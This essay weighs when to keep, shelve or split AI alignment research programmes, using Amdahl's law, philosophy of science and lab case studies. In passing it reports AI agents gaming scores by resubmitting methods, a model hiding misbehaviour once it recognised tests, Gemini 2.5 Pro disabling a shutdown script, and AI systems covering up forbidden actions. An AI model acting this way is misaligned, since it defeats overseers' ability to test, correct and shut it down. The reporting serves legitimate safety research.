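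Suppose that AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. The whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If nine-tenths of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole becomes only 5.3 times as fast. Even if the nine-tenths took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed ten.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* is a small example. AI models translated a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from one proof language into another, with a proof that each translation was correct. They managed 97 per cent without help. People then spent about two person-days on six very hard statements, and the models finished the rest. The company estimates that the whole job would have taken people three person-months, but faster models would not have shortened the two person-days of human work.

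| Last year, with three years left | Slow programme | Quick rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present speed | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Everything ten times as fast | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Only the search for a breakthrough ten times as fast | 0.07 | 0.19 |

In the last row, making a breakthrough usable still takes as many calendar months as before, perhaps because the tests have to run that long. The slow programme needs a full year for this, so it has to find its breakthrough before the speed-up begins and gains nothing from faster searching. The rival needs only half a year, so it still benefits from several months of fast searching.

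Running more copies of an AI system speeds up parallel work, but a chain of ideas that depend on one another goes faster only if each copy thinks faster. Some work that looks serial can be done in parallel. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, rewrote the theorem's proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had been working on this since 2024, and Claude took 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical report, the final proof uses 29,511 smaller theorems, many of which depend on others. But a Lean user can rely on a theorem that nobody has proved yet, as long as everyone agrees on its statement, so thousands of proofs can be written at the same time. Coordinating the agents was difficult because they at first lost track of the larger project.

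The work on Fermat's Last Theorem followed an existing proof, so it could be divided into 29,511 smaller theorems. Work on a programme that still lacks its main idea cannot be divided up this way.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A more impressive result came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. By his account, reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's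 most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independently written programs had checked it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of those programs accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Nobody needed to understand the proof to check it this way. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

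The time savings are just as large when the proof already exists and only has to be verified. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, on the rough assumption that a research article takes twenty times as much effort per page as a textbook.

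Software is closer to the concerns of AI safety. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single program, the operating system kernel seL4. Even CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The seL4 proof establishes more, however. It shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the new proofs show only that certain programs will not crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the new proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. Still, work that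 used to take years now takes much less time.

Employees of AI companies led the work behind all of these results, which gives some support to Teixeira's side of the disagreement with Wentworth. But outsiders checked the Riemann proof on their own machines within a day, so a small group may be able to verify a result it could not have produced.

### Checking alignment research

The Lean checkers could confirm the Riemann proof because Lean's mathematical library already contained an exact statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. This severely limits what proof checking can do for alignment, because nobody has an exact statement of what it means for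 an AI system to do what people intend. A computer could check every line of a theorem's proof in agent foundations without showing that the theorem's definition of an agent fits any real AI system.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people need to (1) be able to evaluate the research, (2) prevent AI systems from secretly working against it, or get good work out of them anyway, and (3) have enough time, data, computing power and staff. He aims for what he calls an alignment MVP (for "minimum viable product"), AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks this is easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and that it could then help with the rest of the work while people continued to supervise it.

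Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest work to evaluate is judged by whether a number went up, such as a score on a test of honesty. People evaluate what he calls normal science using experiments or mathematical proof, and experts mostly come to agree. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking about it, and they reach agreement much less reliably that way. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use the results to find better ways of judging the conceptual work.

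This is awkward for Nesov, whose examples were agent foundations and decision theory. Their theorems are mathematical and easy to check, but whether they are the right theorems is a conceptual question. So the programmes that most need AI to finish them are among those where people would find it hardest to tell whether AI had succeeded.

Carlsmith notes that people can also judge research by the process that produced it, instead of evaluating the result directly. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory may trust it because of its authors' reputations. When the researchers are AIs, people can watch how they behave on problems that people can check and use that to predict how they will behave on the others. This method fails if an AI deliberately behaves well only where people can check.

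Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research can go badly wrong even if no AI system is working against its users. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Copies of one model share blind spots, so ten AI-written papers may all be wrong for the same reason.

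Shared blind spots can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and that ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system is not doing so. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if they all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong and the results are worthless, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. This difference can arise even if no single paper contains an error of its own.

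Bowkis and colleagues grant that science usually corrects such errors eventually, as it did with the ether. But if people deploy a dangerous system because of a mistaken assessment, they may not get the chance to correct the mistake. The slowness Lakatos defended is harmless only when mistakes can still be corrected later.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The most direct evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get round a model's rules. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the scores to choose its next attempt. For all ten faults, the best method also improved scores on a test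 the agents had never seen, and it still worked on larger models.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents found a better method for all seven faults on which people made proposals, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

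One part of the experiment comes close to testing Nesov's claim. The researchers gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This may not count against handing over human ideas, because every agent in both groups had read a survey of earlier research, most of which people had presumably written. In a single run without the survey, the agents closed about 21 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29. This is weak evidence, but it fits a modest version of Nesov's argument, in which earlier human research helps AI researchers even if a human's choice of direction does not. The faults were also well studied, so the agents had plenty to read. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied the creation of new benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas.

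Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that an AI system doing research might escape detection if it tried harder. They also doubt that the speed will carry over to harder problems. Some faults may show up only when an AI system works on a task for days, and researchers could not then test hundreds of remedies in half an hour each. Alignment research could therefore speed up less than the research that makes AI systems more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

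All of this favours quick programmes with measurable results. In the two-programme example, suppose that the speed-up is 80 per cent likely and that people can check whatever AI systems add to the quick programme. The slow programme then leads only if there is at least an 82 per cent chance that people could also trust what AI systems add to it. That is a high probability to assign to a conceptual agenda in 2026.

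But its members can improve that chance before any speed-up arrives. Another reply to Nesov suggested that if AI help is coming soon, the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach, so that people can hand it off, and evidence about whether it will ultimately work. A team with two ordinary years left might therefore do more good by working out exactly what would count as a solution, and how to recognise one, than by trying to find one.

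## Stopping, shelving or keeping a small team

In the examples so far, a researcher could either stay with a slow programme or leave it for a quicker one, but teams, funders and whole fields have more options. Lakatos defined rejecting a programme as deciding to stop working on it, which one person can do even if nobody else does. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, he also held that "theoretical pluralism" is better than "theoretical monism". A field can have several programmes at once only if some people stay with the ones that most researchers have left.

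### Five options

| Option | What goes on | What it takes to go back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Everything | Nothing, but the year's work is gone |
| Redirect | The same people apply their skills to a different problem | Months at first, longer as people forget or leave |
| Keep a small team | A few people work on the main problem | Hiring and training, which the team can do |
| Shelve | No research, but somebody looks after the records | Time to relearn the work, perhaps a year |
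| Stop | Nothing except the published papers | Almost as much as starting from scratch |

A programme can get money and computers back in a week, but usually not the people who know how to do the work. How hard it is to reverse a decision therefore depends mostly on how many of them are still around. This makes moving a team to a related problem less safe than it looks. The team could return to the old problem within months, but after a few years some members have left and newer members never learned the old work.

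Musgrave advised that fewer people should work on a degenerating programme, without saying how few. The difficulty of restarting a stopped programme suggests a lower limit. A small team has to be big enough to train newcomers and survive a resignation, which probably means at least three or four people, and keeping only one person is closer to shelving the programme.

How much shelving lowers a programme's chance of success depends on the deadline. If the slow programme from the earlier example takes a year to restart, the lost year cuts its chance of a usable result from 0.321 to 0.315 with twenty years left, and from 0.068 to 0.036 with three years left. Shelving therefore suits someone who thinks the deadline is probably near but will know more soon. If 2027 passes without the event she feared, she can restart the programme in 2028 and lose little. If she is sure the deadline is three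 years away, shelving differs little from stopping.

### What a shelved programme has to leave behind

In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how to make it, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. When engineers managed to make it again, they found that the old process had depended on an impurity nobody had known was important.

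Good records would have helped, but written instructions have limits. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described how British laboratories tried to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and all those that got one working had been in contact with people who had already built one.

The score sheet described earlier is a good start for a shelved programme's file. The file also needs things that rarely get into papers, above all a record of which approaches failed and why. For an alignment agenda, it should include code that still runs and copies of the AI models the team experimented on, because a method may have worked only on those models and companies retire old ones.

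The team should also write down what would justify starting again, such as a particular tool becoming available, and name somebody who will check for it once a year. Otherwise the file may do no good. Werbos's thesis on backpropagation was there for anyone to read during the twelve years before the method caught on. (AI systems that can read every old file may make this less of a problem, if people let them work on such programmes.)

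### How a field can divide its people

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) why a field should not put everybody on the programme that looks best. He imagined scientists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either by taking X-ray pictures of it or by building models and guessing. A method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but each extra person adds less than the one before.

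If X-rays look more promising, every scientist who wants to use the better method will choose X-rays. The last few to join will add almost nothing, while nobody builds models. A planner would move people to model-building until one more person would add as much to one method as to the other.

Kitcher's argument can be tried on the two programmes from the earlier example, the slow one with a 0.38 chance of being sound and the quick rival with a 0.2 chance. The field needs at least one of them to produce a usable result in time. If a and b are their chances of doing so, and the success of one has no bearing on the other, the chance of at least one result is

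1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the field divides its effort evenly, and half the effort gives half the rate of breakthroughs. With three years left, a is 0.036 and b is 0.093, or 0.126 together. This is worse than putting everyone on the rival, which gives 0.143. With twenty years left, splitting gives 0.384, which is better than the 0.321 from putting everyone on the slow programme.

The assumption about half the effort matters a great deal. If people get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, a programme with half the people may be more than half as fast. A common model has the rate grow with the square root of the effort. Under that model, half the effort keeps 71 per cent of the rate, and splitting the effort is better even with three years left.

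| Division of effort | 3 years left | 20 years left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on the slow programme | 0.068 | 0.321 |
| All on the quick rival | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| Half on each, half the rate | 0.126 | 0.384 |
| Half on each, 71% of the rate | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| A tenth on the slow programme, rate in proportion to effort | 0.142 | 0.252 |
| A tenth on the slow programme, square-root rule | 0.159 | 0.336 |

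With three years left, splitting effort evenly is better if half the effort keeps at least 60 per cent of the rate of progress. Nobody knows whether it does in alignment research. In a very small field, half a team could instead get much less than half as much done.

The rows for a tenth of the effort are the strongest support for keeping a small team, because they show that a field that mostly believes in the short deadline can protect itself against being wrong while giving up almost nothing. If the deadline is three years away, moving a tenth of the people to the slow programme loses 0.001 under the less favourable rule and gains 0.016 under the other. If the deadline is twenty years away, the move gains at least 0.05.

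A single researcher can get some of the benefit of splitting by working on the programmes in turn. With twenty years left, someone who spends four years on the quick rival and the rest on the slow programme has a chance of about 0.42, which is as good as the best fixed split when the rate is proportional to effort. With three years left, she has too little time for this, and spending half of it on each programme gives a chance of only 0.12. The square-root rule doesn't help her, because its gain comes from moving people off a crowded programme.

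### Getting people to divide themselves

Kitcher also asked how a field could reach a good division of scientists among programmes without a planner. He suggested that vanity might be enough, since scientists who want the credit for a discovery will avoid crowded programmes, where only one or a few people will get it.

Suppose that a hundred researchers have three years left, the square-root rule holds, and everyone on a programme is equally likely to make its breakthrough. If all hundred work on the quick rival, each has a 0.0014 chance of doing so. One who moves alone to the slow programme has a 0.0075 chance, over five times as high. If researchers seek personal glory, others will follow until the two chances are equal, which happens when 19 have moved. The field's chance of a result is then 0.162, close to the 0.164 given by the best possible division, which has 32 people on the slow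 programme.

The result depends on everyone knowing both programmes' chances of success and who works on what. In alignment, people disagree widely about the chances. The result also requires credit to be equally attractive in both programmes. A young researcher who joins an unfashionable programme may lose her salary long before she can win a prize, and whoever pays salaries can undo the effect.

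Keller and colleagues found another difficulty when several people play the slot machines and can see each other's results. Each player would rather let someone else pay to try the risky machine, so the group tries it too little. AI companies are in a similar position with slow safety research, since a company that publishes a breakthrough also helps its rivals.

### Agreeing too soon

In Kitcher's model, scientists know how promising each programme is. The philosopher Kevin Zollman dropped that assumption in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) and simulated scientists who have to find this out.

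In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between two methods, one of which is better. Each scientist starts with an opinion of both. In every round she uses the method she thinks is better, then revises her opinions based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Once everyone thinks a method is worse, nobody uses it, so no new evidence about it appears. A run of bad luck can therefore lead everyone to abandon the better method permanently.

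Zollman found that this happened more often when every scientist could see everyone's results. If the scientists formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results, unlucky results spread slowly, and somebody was usually still using the better method when its results improved. The ring took longer to agree but was right more often. Scientists who started with strong opinions did well even when they all saw each other's results, because they too were slow to abandon a method. But scientists who were both stubborn and isolated did badly because they disagreed for too long, so a field needs disagreement that lasts for some time and then ends.

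Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected early on that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 Palmer looked for bacteria in biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found none, probably because he used a stain that didn't show them. Most people dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

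Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that too much contact does harm in these simulations only when the methods are hard to tell apart, the scientists are few or their samples are small. Unfortunately, alignment research fits that description. A deadline also makes the trade-off harder, since the ring's advantage doesn't help people who have to decide before its members reach agreement.

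### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Real organisations have decided such questions with much less arithmetic, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. It planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and let it do most of the work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured.

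In May 2024, ten months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI said its other research efforts would absorb the work, Quartz reported, but did not say that the research was failing. Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he had disagreed with the leadership about this for some time. He also said the team had been "struggling for compute", as quoted in Lawfare. A separate investigation by Fortune (2024) found that OpenAI never delivered the promised fifth of its compute.

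Lawfare's writer thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. That goes a little beyond the evidence, most of which came from one side of the dispute. A company can believe in a risk and still give its chips to the product that brings in money this year. Either way, the quality of the research does not seem to have decided the outcome. The team's best-known result, from December 2023, was a promising start to a four-year programme. It showed that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can end up better than the weaker one.

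OpenAI officially chose redirection, but it kept few of the people. About 25 remained when the team dissolved, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Some of them took the plan elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another of the eight, also went there and helped run the 2026 experiment in which teams of AI agents found remedies for faults in language models. That was close to what the Superalignment team had set out to do within four years, a period that ends in July 2027. The programme survived because a competitor hired its members, so OpenAI deserves little credit for its survival.

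### MIRI's turn to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming it would also be more moral than people. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and added a more engineering-focused programme in 2017.

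In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. They kept both research programmes going on a smaller scale while they looked for something better. They based this decision on the programme's record, and took about three years to reach it.

A decision announced in January 2024 drew more attention. In a strategy update, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained that MIRI would prioritise persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and communicating with the public, with research probably coming after these. Bourgon gave three reasons. The field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. Research would probably not succeed soon enough unless policy gave it more time. And in 2023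 politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement.

Lack of time was a weaker reason for the change than it may look. In a MIRI poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast for AGI was nine years away. With nine years left, the slow programme in the two-programme example already has the better chance, at 0.21 to 0.20. Technical work looked hopeless to MIRI mainly because it thought the field still had so far to go. MIRI could also have justified the change by arguing that successful policy work would postpone the deadline, which would raise every programme's chances.

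MIRI kept doing research. A staff member added a dissenting note to the update, arguing that research was where MIRI had most to offer in the longer run, and that it should do technical work regulators could use, such as on safety standards. A harsher commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Zollman's simulations give the prediction about discouragement some support, since a respected group's opinion can move a small field.

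Yudkowsky and Soares went further than their institute. They thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting any technical alignment, which amounts to shelving the entire field, possibly for decades. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) described an extinction-scale catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research, but it still supported some alignment research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

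### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

Some recent decisions are about methods, which is closer to what Lakatos had in mind. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the computations inside a neural network are doing. Its ambitious version aims to reverse-engineer the network more or less completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up that aim and would work on whatever seemed most useful for making AGI go well.

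One reason was that ambitious work, their own and other people's, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models that act in complicated environments. Another reason was that more capable models had made it possible to study new questions by experiment, which gave them better things to work on than before. They also thought AGI might come fairly soon.

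Their account of sparse autoencoders is a good example of a team judging its own work. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, where each item ideally stands for something a person can recognise. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and measured how accurately they reproduced the original activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough or what it would allow them to do.

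The researchers learned more from predictions that could fail. They had expected a classifier built from dictionary items to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The tools also did no better than a simpler method in a case that mattered. In 2025 Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern of activity that went with noticing a test, the misbehaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8 per cent.

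By Lakatos's standards the failed predictions count against the programme, but it also had successes. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Nanda and colleagues therefore kept the tools for that purpose and gave up most of their other work on them. They thought the technique had some use, but not enough to justify the resources the field was putting into it. Their judgement was about whether the work was worth pursuing, and it leaves open whether complete reverse-engineering is possible.

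The new work starts with the simplest method available. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it complied every time. Google DeepMind's companion post gives most prominence to working out whether a misbehaving model is scheming or confused, and to monitors that read a model's internal activity and take little compute.

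The team also tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign that it is. Lakatos might have called this cruel to budding programmes. But the check applies to a single approach, and a researcher may then try another approach to the same problem. The team would also allow longer in areas where experiments take longer. It worries more about researchers drifting for months than about them stopping too early. It does not know which mistake is more common, but it expects most researchers to persist too long.

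Richard Ngo, who once worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made the strongest objection in the comments. He doubted that anyone could have said in advance how a great breakthrough would be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. He feared that a generation of researchers would give up on a deep understanding of intelligence without knowing what they had given up on. Another commenter replied that most progress comes in small steps. Neither side of this old disagreement had figures. Newton, like Prout, is a poor guide to the odds of success because he is a famous success.

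*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a narrower point that is harder to dismiss. If interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a test, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, which may not be the work that produces understanding. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the opposite complaint, that the ambitious approach had dominated for years and its disappointing outcome was foreseeable.

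Both complaints are about how many people should work on each approach, and Nanda and colleagues answered in those terms. They wanted some of the field to continue with basic science, and they wanted reverse-engineering to be "one bet among many". They thought an additional researcher would do more good on practical problems, but admitted they found it hard to tell whether ambitious work was overcrowded, which Kitcher's planner would need to know.

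Nanda had already been blunter in September 2025. Wiblin introduced an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast by reporting that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was probably dead. Others disagree, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who published a defence of the ambitious programme within days of the December announcement.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

A year later Anthropic's team, long the best-known advocates of the ambitious programme, made a similar shift. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's main focus had been a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

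Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than with failure. Safety researchers rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. They also need to see what alignment training changes, because it "often generalizes poorly", Lindsey writes.

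In the rule p × V > c, the chance p that the old programme succeeds may not have changed. But c, the value of the other work its researchers could do, has gone up because they now have urgent work that few others can do, as in the earlier case of the slow vaccine.

The team has kept some basic research on how models think and on how what they learn in training carries over to new situations, and it still works on methods. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved version of a tool that reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. The earlier version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added mostly noise. The new one sorts the model's activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings. The work came out of a fellowship programme, which is a cheap way to continue a line of research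 and train people who could expand it later.

Critics have had only two days to respond, but the objections to Google DeepMind's change apply here too, and Zollman's result adds another. The two teams are in close contact. Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind announcement, which also describes his team's way of working. If the same run of disappointing results has discouraged both teams, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and the ambitious programme could lose most of its people before its luck can change.

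That has not happened yet. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee now at Goodfire. A deal would bring money to interpretability but leave one fewer group that makes its own decisions.
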